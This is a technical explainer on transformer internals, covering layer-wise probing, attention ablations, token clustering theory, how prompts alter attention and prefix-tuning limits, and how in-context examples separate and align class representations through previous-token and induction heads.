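| Hidden state | Probe loss for the previous token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, layer 10 | 2.16 | 12% |
| Ordinary transformer, layer 12 | 3.98 | 2% |
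| State stack, layer 12 | 2.03 | 13% |
| Prediction stack, layer 4 | 3.44 | 3% |
| Prediction stack, layer 12 | 4.45 | 1% |

The previous token stayed readable through the last layer of the state stack, but the stack never became good at predicting the next token. Depth alone therefore doesn't erase the context, which fades where the model forms its prediction.

Sharing one vector between the two uses also seems to make predictions worse. In smaller versions with six layers per stack, separating the two uses lowered the prediction loss from 2.865 to 2.838, with the same computation and number of non-embedding parameters. Giving every prediction layer access to the final state lowered the loss further, to 2.801.

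These are small models, but He and Su found the same trend in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As depth increased, a linear fit got worse at predicting the indices of the previous and current tokens and better at predicting the index of the next token.

Class information should likewise last into the final layers where it helps predict the next token. In "The film was not good. Sentiment:", the sentiment determines the next token after the colon, so the last layers have to preserve it there. At "good", the next token is probably a full stop whether the review is positive or negative, so the sentiment can fade without making the prediction worse. Topic may remain readable into later layers because it affects so many of the words in a text.

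Image models provide further evidence that the training objective matters. Skean and colleagues probed five of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In four, accuracy rose up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, did best in its middle layers. It was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the peak in the middle. It can't be the only cause, because BERT also did better in its intermediate layers and doesn't predict the next token.

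Odonnat and colleagues found that a difference between training and test data can also make intermediate layers do best. Even image models not trained to predict the next patch did best in intermediate layers on drawings, which differ greatly from the photographs typical of their training. In a separate test, the researchers probed one image model before and after further training on a new task. When the new images were very different from the original training data, the middle layers did best before the further training, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers. This fits the early work on image classifiers, in which training and testing used the same classes and probes improved with depth.

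A probe's accuracy can drop in the last layers even though the information is still there, since different prompts almost surely have different final hidden states. Suppose two classes lie at +1 and −1 along some direction, and the last layers add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. Normalisation divides everything by about 10, leaving the classes at +0.1 and −0.1. A flat boundary still separates them, but a probe needs weights ten times as large to produce the same scores, and a penalty on large weights discourages that. The last layers can also improve the output without making any class more separable. Examples in the prompt, for instance, can cause these layers to align already separable classes with the directions the readout uses.

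### What attention and feed-forward layers do at each depth

Researchers can suppress a layer's attention or its feed-forward step during a run. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) used this to find when a trained GPT-style model has gathered the context it needs. They suppressed the information that attention brings in from other tokens, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through all later ones, and compared the predictions at each position with those of the normal run.

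The later they started, the less the predictions generally changed. The depth at which a prediction became stable varied between tokens, even within one prompt. Nishikawa and colleagues interpret this to mean that attention in earlier layers combines information from different tokens and largely determines the model's eventual output, while later feed-forward layers mainly refine and stabilise each position separately.

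If this is right, any late gain in separability has to come from feed-forward layers and normalisation working on information already present. But the design exaggerates the difference between early and late attention. Starting at layer 2 of a 12-layer model suppresses attention in eleven layers, while starting at layer 11 suppresses it in two, so the effect would shrink with a later start even if all attention layers mattered equally.

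The negation experiment by Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem because it restricted attention in only a few neighbouring layers at a time. Restricting attention in much later layers had little effect, which supports the idea that attention matters less near the end, at least for this task.

Kim removed layers one at a time from a model with a 12-layer state stack and a 12-layer prediction stack, in which each prediction layer reads the state at its own depth. Removing early layers hurt performance most in the state stack, while in the prediction stack the harm increased towards the top. The layers therefore contribute unequally, although removing an early layer also does harm because all later layers build on its output.

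### How tokens cluster within a text

There is also a mathematical theory of what happens when attention layers are stacked without end. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, treat the tokens of a text as particles and depth as time t. Each particle moves according to

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij V x_j

where a_ij are the softmax attention weights and V is the value matrix. An ordinary residual layer corresponds to a single time step of this motion. The model has one attention head, uses the same weights at every depth and has no feed-forward layers. Every token can attend to every other token.

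Without normalisation, the vectors can grow without limit, so Geshkovski and colleagues study the rescaled tokens e^(−tV) x_i. They prove that these tokens approach simple shapes that depend on the eigenvalues of V. If V is the identity matrix and the query and key matrices satisfy a positivity condition, the tokens move to the boundary of a convex polytope, usually to its corners. There are far fewer corners than tokens, so many tokens end up at the same corner. If V has a single largest eigenvalue that is positive, and the queries and keys satisfy a condition, each token approaches one of at most three parallel hyperplanes.

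With a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. In versions of the theory that keep every token at length 1, V repeatedly stretches the first token along ξ, the eigenvector of V with the largest eigenvalue, until it points towards ξ or −ξ. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that if V has distinct positive eigenvalues, every later token also ends at ξ or −ξ from almost any starting point.

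*Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this two-cluster result for weights that can change with depth. The proof requires a symmetric value matrix whose eigenvectors stay fixed, and a limit on how strongly attention scores can favour directions away from ξ. Under these conditions, once the earlier tokens have settled, the next one keeps returning close to ξ or −ξ.

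*Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves the original conjecture with a counterexample that has only two tokens in a plane. V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, so ξ = (1, 0). The first token is at (1, 0) and the second is at (−0.8, 0.6). The attention score between two tokens is (25/9) ln 2 ≈ 1.93 times the product of their second coordinates.

The second token's score is then 0 for the first token and 1.93 × 0.6² = ln 2 for itself, so the softmax weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The attention output is

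1/3 (8, 0) + 2/3 (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2) = 2 × (−0.8, 0.6)

It points in the same direction as the second token, so adding it and rescaling to length 1 leaves the token where it was, away from both ξ and −ξ.

The position is also stable. If the second token drifts towards (−1, 0), its second coordinate shrinks and it attends less to itself, so the first token pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, it attends more to itself, and V pushes it back towards (−1, 0). In 38% of 20,000 simulations from random starting points, the second token ended away from the axis of ξ.

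For two tokens in a plane, Yi also found the exact condition. Suppose the score is a times the product of the first coordinates plus b times the product of the second, with a ≥ 0. Some value matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues then has a stable position off the axis if and only if

b − a > (1 + a)/2

In the example, a is 0 and b is 1.93, so the condition holds. With three tokens, there can be three stable clusters, each at least 90 degrees from the others. So the value matrix alone doesn't determine where the clusters form or how many there are. This doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, because Yi's examples violate its condition on the scores. But Yi proved that when the largest eigenvalue of V is repeated and a mild further condition holds, every arrangement except a single cluster is unstable.

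### From clusters of tokens to classes of texts

Tokens clustering within one text is different from classes separating across texts. The theory describes all the tokens of a single text, while a sentiment probe classifies hidden states from many texts, often taken at the same position. Suppose every token of every review moves to (1, 0). Each review's tokens then cluster perfectly, but favourable and unfavourable reviews are indistinguishable. The classes can also be separable while the tokens within each review stay scattered, if the hidden states at the final colon lie on opposite sides of a boundary for the two classes.

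Geshkovski and colleagues note a resemblance to *neural collapse*, in which the later layers of a trained image classifier draw each class into a tight cluster. But those clusters consist of different images with the same label, and they form during training, whereas the clustering theory takes the weights as given and uses no labels.

To connect clustering to linear separability, we would need to know which cluster each text's last token ends up in. If the last tokens of favourable reviews ended at ξ and those of unfavourable ones at −ξ, clustering would separate the classes, and the number of stable positions would limit how many classes it could keep apart. Training would have to shape the attention weights so that the starting points leading to each cluster match the classes, and none of the three theories shows that it does.

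Skean and colleagues have a theorem that seems to offer a link. It uses an entropy that measures how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions. Take the matrix of all dot products between the vectors, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p_i, and compute

S = −log Σ p_i²

The *prompt entropy* is this measure applied to the tokens of one text, and it is low when the tokens cluster. The *dataset entropy* is the same measure applied to the average vectors of N texts. According to the theorem, if the vectors have D entries, the dataset entropy is about log(D²/N) when the prompt entropy is as high as possible, and only about log(D²/N³) when it is as low as possible. Clustering within texts would then make it harder to tell texts apart.

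However, the proof leaves out the division by the sum of the eigenvalues. With that step included, both cases give log N, because scaling all the average vectors by the same factor doesn't change the shares p_i. The theorem also assumes that the average vectors of different texts point in random directions, so it can't explain how texts of the same class cluster. The paper's measurements give no evidence that clustering is harmful. In Pythia, prompt entropy is lowest in the middle layers, where the model also tends to do best on the benchmark tasks.

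An experiment could directly test whether token clustering is connected to class separability. Using the same labelled texts for both, researchers would measure at each layer how tightly the tokens of each text cluster and how separable the classes are at the last token. They would then change the attention scores to weaken the clustering and check whether separability changes more than it does after an equally large random change.

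## How does text placed before an input change what a layer computes?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Attention is the only way an instruction such as "Classify the sentiment of this review" can affect the hidden states of the review that follows it. For a single attention head, an exact formula describes the effect.

### The effect on one head

Consider one head at one token of the review. Hold that token's query fixed, along with the keys and values of the review's tokens (the *content*). Let s_j be the head's score for content token j, and let o be the head's weighted average of the content's values. Now place prompt tokens with scores s_p and values v_p in front, and write

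Z_C = Σ_j exp(s_j)

Z_P = Σ_p exp(s_p)

Without the prompt, content token j has the weight exp(s_j) / Z_C. With the prompt, its weight is exp(s_j) / (Z_C + Z_P). If λ = Z_P / (Z_C + Z_P) is the prompt's share of the total, every content weight has shrunk by the same factor, 1 − λ, and so

new output = (1 − λ) o + λ u

where u is the average of the prompt's values, weighted by exp(s_p). Multiplying by W_O afterwards is linear and doesn't affect the argument.

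Suppose the content tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, and a single prompt token has a score of 2. Then λ is about 0.40.

| Token | Score | Weight without the prompt | Weight with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Content 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Content 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Prompt | 2 | none | 0.40 |

The first content token has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of the second in both cases. A prompt token with a higher score would reduce all three weights further, but it could not change their order.

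Petrov, Torr and Bibi used this result to find the limits of three kinds of prompt in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). An ordinary prompt consists of real tokens. A *soft prompt* is a short series of input vectors trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. *Prefix-tuning* adds such vectors at every attention layer. A soft prompt can imitate any ordinary prompt, and a prefix can imitate any soft prompt, so a limit on prefix-tuning applies to all three. In the first layer of LLaMA, a prefix did leave the relative attention within the content unchanged. The head also divided its attention among the prefix vectors almost identically for every input, so u was nearly constant.

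A prompt can make inseparable classes separable because λ depends on the input. If λ and u were the same for every input, the prompt would apply an invertible affine map to the head's outputs, which can't separate such classes. Suppose two reviews have the same three values, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 in one and 4, 3 and 2 in the other. The softmax gives both reviews the same weights, so the head's outputs are identical. Adding a prompt token with a score of 2 makes λ 0.40 for the first review and 0.08 for the second, so the outputs differ. They now reflect a difference in total score that the softmax otherwise removes. A marker at the start of the text can have the same effect, even without an instruction.

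### Position encodings and later layers

The formula assumes that adding the prompt leaves the content's queries, keys and values unchanged. Whether that holds in the first layer depends on how the model represents position. If it adds a position vector to each embedding, a ten-token prompt moves the first word of the review from position 1 to position 11, which changes its query, key and value. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate queries and keys so that position affects a score only through the distance between the two tokens, so moving both by ten places doesn't change the score.

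From the second layer on, the content's hidden states already contain something from the prompt, and the order of the weights can change. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. If the prompt is a single token, content token i leaves the first layer as

(1 − λ_i) t_i + λ_i u

where t_i is its output without the prompt. The second layer computes queries and keys from these mixtures, so its score for a pair of content tokens has four terms. One is the old score, reduced by the factor (1 − λ_i)(1 − λ_j). Another measures how well u, used as a query, matches t_j, used as a key.

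For example, let λ be 0.4 for every token, and let the old scores be 2 for "film" and 1 for "good". They shrink to 0.72 and 0.36. If u as a query scores 5 with "good" and 0 with "film", the new term adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.2 to the score of "good", raising it to 1.56. The other two terms are the same for both words, so the head now attends more to "good" than to "film". Changing the weights is more flexible than adding a prompt, because it can alter how any two content tokens match, while each term that the prompt adds depends on at most one of them.

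Later layers can also attend directly to the instruction. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a vision-language model that lists letters from left to right unless it is prompted to use the opposite order. Blocking 16 of its 1,152 attention heads, all in layers 18 to 23, from attending to the instruction restored the left-to-right order in 98.4% of new lists. With all the other heads blocked instead, the model still used the requested order in 98.4% of lists.

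### Before or after the text

Because of the causal mask, an instruction after a review can affect only its own tokens and later ones, such as the final colon, which may then take different information from the review. An instruction before the review can also change how the model encodes the review, but the instruction's own tokens can't take any information from it. This is a disadvantage if the instruction includes something that the model has to compare with the review.

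Answer options are a good example. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 decoder-only models with up to 9 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice reading questions.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.3% |
| The same, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | 42.5% |
| Question, options, passage | 54.5% |
| The same, with the options' hidden states copied from the first prompt | 60.5% |
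| Question, options, passage, options again | 62.8% |

When the passage comes after the options, the final token can still attend to both, but the model has computed the options' hidden states without the passage. Copying in hidden states from the passage-first order, or repeating the options after the passage, recovers part of the lost accuracy. Blocking attention lowered accuracy far below that of the passage-last order, so it probably did other damage.

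Order mattered much less in models without a causal mask on the prompt. The accuracy gap between the two orders was 2.3 points for Flan-T5 and almost zero for BERT and its relatives, though these models also differ from the others in size and training. Unfamiliarity with the reversed format seems to explain little, since five solved examples in that format improved accuracy by only 3.1 points. But the mask alone can't explain why the reversed order lowered accuracy by 22.4 points when the correct answer was option A and only 9.9 when it was option D. Ok and Lee attribute this difference to option D's closeness to the passage, but option D's tokens can't attend to the passage any more than option A's can.

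For short texts, the wording around the input may matter more than the mask. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared prompts that keep the instruction next to the input with a prompt that puts the instruction and labels first, then the input, then a request for the answer. On single-sentence classification, the second kind of prompt made every model less accurate, by up to 47 percentage points on a set of news topics. It had no such effect on reasoning questions. The paper suggests that a lone sentence without an adjacent instruction could be text to classify or text to continue.

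In long documents, an instruction's effect depends on its distance from the text it applies to. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on filling in missing sentences and moved the instruction from the end of the document to the middle or near the beginning. Accuracy rose for blanks near the instruction and fell for more distant ones.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested directly whether an instruction placed before a text improves the encoding of the text itself, which these accuracies don't show. It used prompts like 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. In all 16 models, the last letter was easier to decode from the word's hidden states in these prompts than in a neutral sentence. A follow-up experiment compared this prompt with 'In the word "cat", the last letter is', where the question comes after the word. The question-first version did better in only 11 of the 16 models,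 which could easily be chance. The opening "In the word", which contains no question, also made the letter easier to decode than the neutral sentence did. The preceding text therefore changes the encoding, but the improvement may have little to do with the question.

*Represented but misread* (2026) examined what changes in a model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It swapped hidden states at layer 16 between versions of a model from before and after this stage. When the question came before the text, swapping the text's own hidden states changed performance by only 3 to 22% of the difference between the versions. Swapping the hidden states at the few positions after the text transferred at least 42% of the difference in all four cases. Much of what post-training changed therefore appears at later positions, even when the model has seen the question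 before reading the text.

### What a prompt can and cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues used small transformers to test how the limit on attention matters in practice. A one-layer, one-head model learned to sort ten digits in ascending order by attending to the smallest ones first, and was right 91% of the time. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Using a one-vector prefix instead gave 0% accuracy, because the prefix couldn't make the head attend to the largest digits first.

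They next trained a four-head model on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to every digit, and adding 2 to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model performed the intended one about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on a chosen task to 90–98%. The attention outputs at the last input token formed a separate cluster for each task when the prefixes were present, whereas without a prefix, the task the model was about to perform could not be identified from them. A shift towards u can therefore select a skill that the model already has.

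A prefix can also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, ten prefix vectors reached 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting and then adding 1, but only 1% on replacing each number with how often it occurs. In a four-layer model, a small weight update (LoRA) reached 92% accuracy on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%. These failures are experimental findings, because the formula for one head doesn't prove that prefixes must fail in deeper models, where re-ranking is possible. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far these results apply to large language models, which have learned many more skills.

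*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar limit in terms of probability. It treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and the prompt as evidence about the current task. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by how well the task fits the prompt, so a task with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the prompt, and the model can adapt to that task only if its weights are trained.

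### Why prompts can still be universal

A few months later, the same team proved something that looks like the opposite. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that one attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. The prefix alone determines which function. Each prefix vector contains a point p_k on the sphere and the function's value there, f(p_k). For an input x, the head computes

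output = Σ_k exp(κ x · p_k) f(p_k) / Σ_k exp(κ x · p_k)

The constant κ controls how strongly nearby points dominate the average. If a circle has one point at 0° with value 0 and another at 90° with value 1, and κ is 5, an input at 30° gives 0.14 and one at 60° gives 0.86. With more points and a larger κ, the head can approximate any continuous curve.

The prefix may need to be extremely long. On a sphere of dimension m, Petrov and colleagues prove that an error of ε can be reached with a prefix whose length grows like (1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²). For m = 8, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by more than 10^113. They note that a much shorter prefix could be enough.

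Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, found that the attention head doesn't need special weights. With random weights, one can almost always find prompt vectors that produce the required scores and values by solving a set of linear equations. The resulting soft prompt makes a one-layer attention network approximate any function of a single input token, as long as the function doesn't change too abruptly.

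The assumptions behind the two universality proofs, and behind two further results on prompts made of real tokens, differ from those behind the experiments on sorting and counting.

| Result | Prompt | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt can't re-rank the content within one layer (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) | any | any | several tokens |
| A prompt can select any continuous function on a sphere (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) | freely chosen vectors | chosen for the purpose | one token |
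| The same for a broad class of functions (Hsu and Lai) | freely chosen vectors | random | one token |
| A prompt can select any computable function (*Ask, and it shall be given*) | real tokens | chosen for the purpose | a sequence |
| No model can give every possible set of answers (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) | real tokens, limited length | any | a sequence |

With only one content token, there is nothing to re-rank. Both constructions also make the token's attention to itself negligible, so λ is close to 1 and the output is almost entirely u. The input still matters because its query determines how the head weights the prompt's values. In *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) explains the apparent contradiction by attributing the prompt's power to how the input attends to it, rather than to any change in attention within the input.

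The construction in the 2024 paper needs T + 2 attention layers for inputs of T tokens, with weights so specific that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce them. For a one-layer model with fixed weights, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a dataset of two examples that share a token and proves that no soft prompt can make the model give the right output for both. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality for transformers with one layer and one head, but also proves that memorising arbitrary data can take exponentially many soft-prompt vectors. Whether models trained on ordinary text are universal in this sense is still unknown.

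Prompts made of real tokens have further limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. They say this differs from the result on computable functions because that result uses a specially constructed transformer. But their theorem covers every choice of weights in their architecture, so the two papers must also use different definitions of a transformer or of solving a task.

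Yu and colleagues also studied extreme prompt lengths, and the formula for one head helps explain their results. If all tokens had equal scores, λ would be the prompt's share of the tokens. Ten prompt tokens before 990 others would have 1% of the weight, and 9,900 before 100 others would have 99%. Unequal scores can change these shares, but only by a limited factor in a fixed model with a finite vocabulary. A prompt that is very short compared with the answer therefore hardly changes the average loss per token. With a very long prompt, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. The theorems don't specify the length at which a particular model would start to behave this way.

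### A context as a change of weights

We can describe the effect of a prompt in another way, by keeping the attention output from the run without the prompt and changing the weights of the next layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, did this for an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Let A(x) be the attention output at token x without the context C, and A(C, x) the output with it. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layer, and let δ = A(C, x) − A(x). The changed matrix W + ΔW has to turn A(x) into what W makes of A(C, x), which means that ΔW A(x) = W δ. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

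ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

This matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one and its output is always a multiple of W δ. For a single head with a fixed query and fixed content, δ is λ(u − o) multiplied by W_O.

The formula works only if A(x) isn't zero. It also leaves out the skip connection, which carries the attention output past the feed-forward layer. With a skip connection, the bias at the end of the block must also change by δ. In a deep model, every block needs its own ΔW and bias change. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

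The weight change ΔW differs from token to token. Suppose W is the identity matrix, A(x) is (1, 0) and A(C, x) is (1, 1). Then δ is (0, 1), and ΔW turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). But at another token, where the attention output without the context is (0, 1), the same ΔW adds nothing, even if the context changes the attention output there. A context therefore isn't generally equivalent to one new set of weights. In a one-layer regression model, Dherin and colleagues could still approximate its effect with a single ΔW fitted to many input tokens. The approximation became more accurate on new tokens as the number of fitted tokens increased to 100.

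They also add the context one token at a time and write the successive changes of W as steps of gradient descent. This isn't evidence that the model learns by gradient descent, because any sequence of changes can take this form. If a weight goes from 1 to 3, for example, the change is a gradient step of size h on the loss

L(W) = −2W / h

since the slope is −2/h and the step is −h times the slope, or 2. A sequence of random weights would pass the same test with a new loss at each step. Dherin and colleagues say as much themselves, and their identity also holds for untrained models and meaningless prompts.

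Showing that a model learns by gradient descent requires evidence that its steps follow the gradient of the error on the task in the prompt. Dherin and colleagues prove this for one special case, a model with linear attention followed by a single linear layer, with weights chosen by hand. In this case, the context has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the squared error over all the examples. Such weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

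Their experiments provide some evidence for trained models. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes reduced the test error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of change pointed in similar directions. The similar error curves are weak evidence, since any method that learns from the examples would reduce the error. The similar directions are more specific evidence, but gradient descent is a natural way to solve regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the rewriting, again with a rank-one change, and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

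## Why can classes be separable and the answer still wrong?

Classes are linearly separable if some flat boundary divides them, but the model's readout uses one particular boundary, which may not divide them. Suppose class A has hidden states at (1, 3) and (−1, 3), class B has them at (1, −3) and (−1, −3), and the readout uses only the first coordinate, choosing A when it is positive. A probe that uses the second coordinate classifies all four states correctly, but the model gets only two right because each class has one state on either side of the readout's boundary.

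Adding (2, 0) to the states of A and (−2, 0) to those of B corrects the answers. The states of A are then at (3, 3) and (1, 3), and those of B are at (−1, −3) and (−3, −3), so the sign of the first coordinate gives the class. A single linear step can make both changes by adding two thirds of the second coordinate to the first. This step is invertible, so it doesn't change whether the classes are linearly separable.

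### An upper limit on accuracy

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, proved a theorem about this for classification. Take the final hidden states of n queries with the labels A and B. For a vector w of length 1, let S(w) be the share of states on the correct side of the boundary through the origin perpendicular to w, with w · h ≥ 0 for class A and w · h < 0 for class B. Let S* be the largest value of S(w) over all directions. Theorem 1 is

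accuracy ≤ S*

The proof is short. If the model could output only the two label words, it would choose A whenever (u_A − u_B) · h ≥ 0, where u_A and u_B are the label words' rows in the readout. Its accuracy would then be S(w) for the direction of u_A − u_B, which can't exceed the maximum over all directions. Allowing the rest of the vocabulary can only turn right answers into wrong ones. (The paper's appendix prints this last inequality backwards, but the result holds.)

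Accuracy equals S* when two conditions hold. The first is that one of the two label words outscores every other word for each query, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment. The second is that u_A − u_B points in a direction that achieves S*, which they call directional alignment. With more than two labels, the limit on accuracy is a weighted average of S* over all pairs of classes. For example, if three classes are equally common and each pair has an S* of 90%, accuracy can be at most 90%.

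The readout has no offset, so its boundary passes through the origin. This matters when both classes are on the same side of the origin, such as A at (3, 0) and B at (1, 0). A threshold of 2 on the first coordinate separates them, but no boundary through the origin does, so S* is only 50%. Yang and colleagues couldn't search all directions for the best one, so they trained a logistic classifier on half of the queries and tested it on the other half. Their classifier has an offset, so it would score 100% in this example.

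The classifier's score and S* should also be kept separate because the test samples are small. The researchers used at most 1,000 test queries per dataset, and even their smallest model has hidden states with 2,048 entries. By Cover's count, any labelling of so few points in general position is separable, so S* would be 100% even for random labels. The theorem sets a useful limit on accuracy only if S* refers to all possible queries, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out queries is closer to that version of S*.

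### Separation first, alignment later

*In-context learning* means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. To see what the examples contribute, Yang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They put either eight labelled examples or none before each query. One dataset involves classifying film reviews by sentiment, another classifying sentences by whether they are subjective, and a third classifying questions by the type of answer they require. The other three involve judging whether one sentence follows from another.

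At each layer, the researchers took the hidden state of the query's last token and used the logistic classifier to measure separability. To measure alignment, they used the logit lens and several statistics about the direction u_A − u_B, including the distance between the class averages along that direction divided by the spread within the classes.

In Llama 2 70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. It was almost as high without examples in the prompt as with them. Alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in later layers, mainly when there were examples. Final accuracy was 80.57% with examples and 0.24% without. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 hardly changed separability but steadily improved alignment, as did choosing examples similar to the query. The other models showed the same two stages.

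The 0.24% accuracy makes the model without examples look worse than it is. A prompt like "I like this movie. Sentiment:" doesn't limit the answer to "positive" or "negative", but the researchers counted any other word as an error. The model may well have recognised the praise and expressed it in a different word.

Yang and colleagues also applied the readout to the directions in which the hidden states of film reviews vary most. In Llama 2 70B, this gave unrelated words at layer 20, but "negative" ranked second at layer 21. The remaining variation seems to interfere with the answer, since keeping only the ten strongest directions raised the logit lens's accuracy by more than 10%, especially in the layers just after alignment began to rise. For the six question types, keeping only one or two directions lowered accuracy at every layer.

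*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., 2026) repeated the layer-by-layer analysis on Llama-3-8B with film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and question types (TREC). Only AG News was new. On all three datasets, linear probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment rose only in the final ones. The paper measured alignment as the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the readout row of the correct label. This is less specific than measuring along the direction u_A − u_B, because it can also rise when the hidden state moves towards all the label words at once.

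Another experiment in the same paper helps to show what goes wrong without examples. Choraria and colleagues averaged the difference that examples make to the hidden state over many queries. They added this average vector c, multiplied by a strength λ, to the hidden state h₀ of a query without examples, and applied the readout. On film reviews, this was right up to about 86% of the time, compared with about 95% for the model with real examples. The difference between the scores of the two labels is

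(u₊ − u₋) · h₀ + λ (u₊ − u₋) · c

The second term is the same for every review, so it can move the threshold between the labels but can't change how the reviews are ordered along u₊ − u₋. The vector can also raise both label words above the rest of the vocabulary. For 86% of the answers to be right, at least 86% of the hidden states computed without examples must already have been on the correct side of a boundary perpendicular to u₊ − u₋ with the right offset.

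For these reviews, then, the main problem without examples was a wrong threshold or competition from other words. The direction was already fairly good, although Yang and colleagues see a poor direction as the bottleneck in Llama 2 70B. The 86% comes from the best combination of layers and λ. The method did much worse on AG News and TREC, so the direction may matter more when there are more classes.

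### How attention heads use the examples

Two kinds of attention head can work together to bring the label words into the answer, for example with the prompt "Dull plot. Sentiment: negative. Great cast. Sentiment: positive. Loved it. Sentiment:".

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one before it. At "negative" and "positive", it adds to the hidden state the information that a colon came just before.
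2. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final colon computes a query that matches tokens preceded by a colon. It therefore attends to "negative" and "positive".
3. The induction head copies what it finds there, adding vectors close to u₋ and u₊ to the final colon's hidden state.

These steps don't yet determine which label scores higher. If the head attends equally to both labels, it adds roughly the same mixture of u₋ and u₊ for every review. That raises the scores of the two label words above the rest of the vocabulary but doesn't separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. For the right label to score higher, the head has to attend more to the examples that resemble the query, or other parts of the model have to raise that label's score.

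Yang and colleagues tested how much these heads matter by setting the outputs of the top 10% of each kind to zero. In Llama 2 70B, that is about 512 of 5,120 heads. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other heads, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy with eight examples, averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
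|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |

In the three largest models, removing random heads did little harm. In the other four, it caused a drop of 27 to 38 percentage points, so part of the damage there comes from removing a tenth of the heads, regardless of which ones.

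Removing the previous-token heads strongly reduced separability, even in prompts without examples. This makes sense if these heads help to combine neighbouring words such as "not" and "good". Removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but lowered every measure of alignment. In prompts without examples, removing the induction heads had practically no effect on separability or alignment, because there were no labels to copy.

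Removing the top 10% of previous-token heads hardly changed most of the alignment measures, which fits the three steps less well. If induction heads find the labels with the help of previous-token heads, removing those heads should also have ruined alignment. The induction heads may have other ways to find the labels, or the remaining previous-token heads may have been enough.

### How accuracy can fall below chance

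Guessing at random among the labels would give an average accuracy of about 39% on these six datasets. Without its induction heads, Llama 2 70B was right only 2.50% of the time. It can do worse than random guessing because it may output any word in the vocabulary, not just the labels. The answer is wrong if a third word scores higher than both "positive" and "negative", even when the classes are perfectly separable and the model scores "positive" above "negative" for the right reviews.

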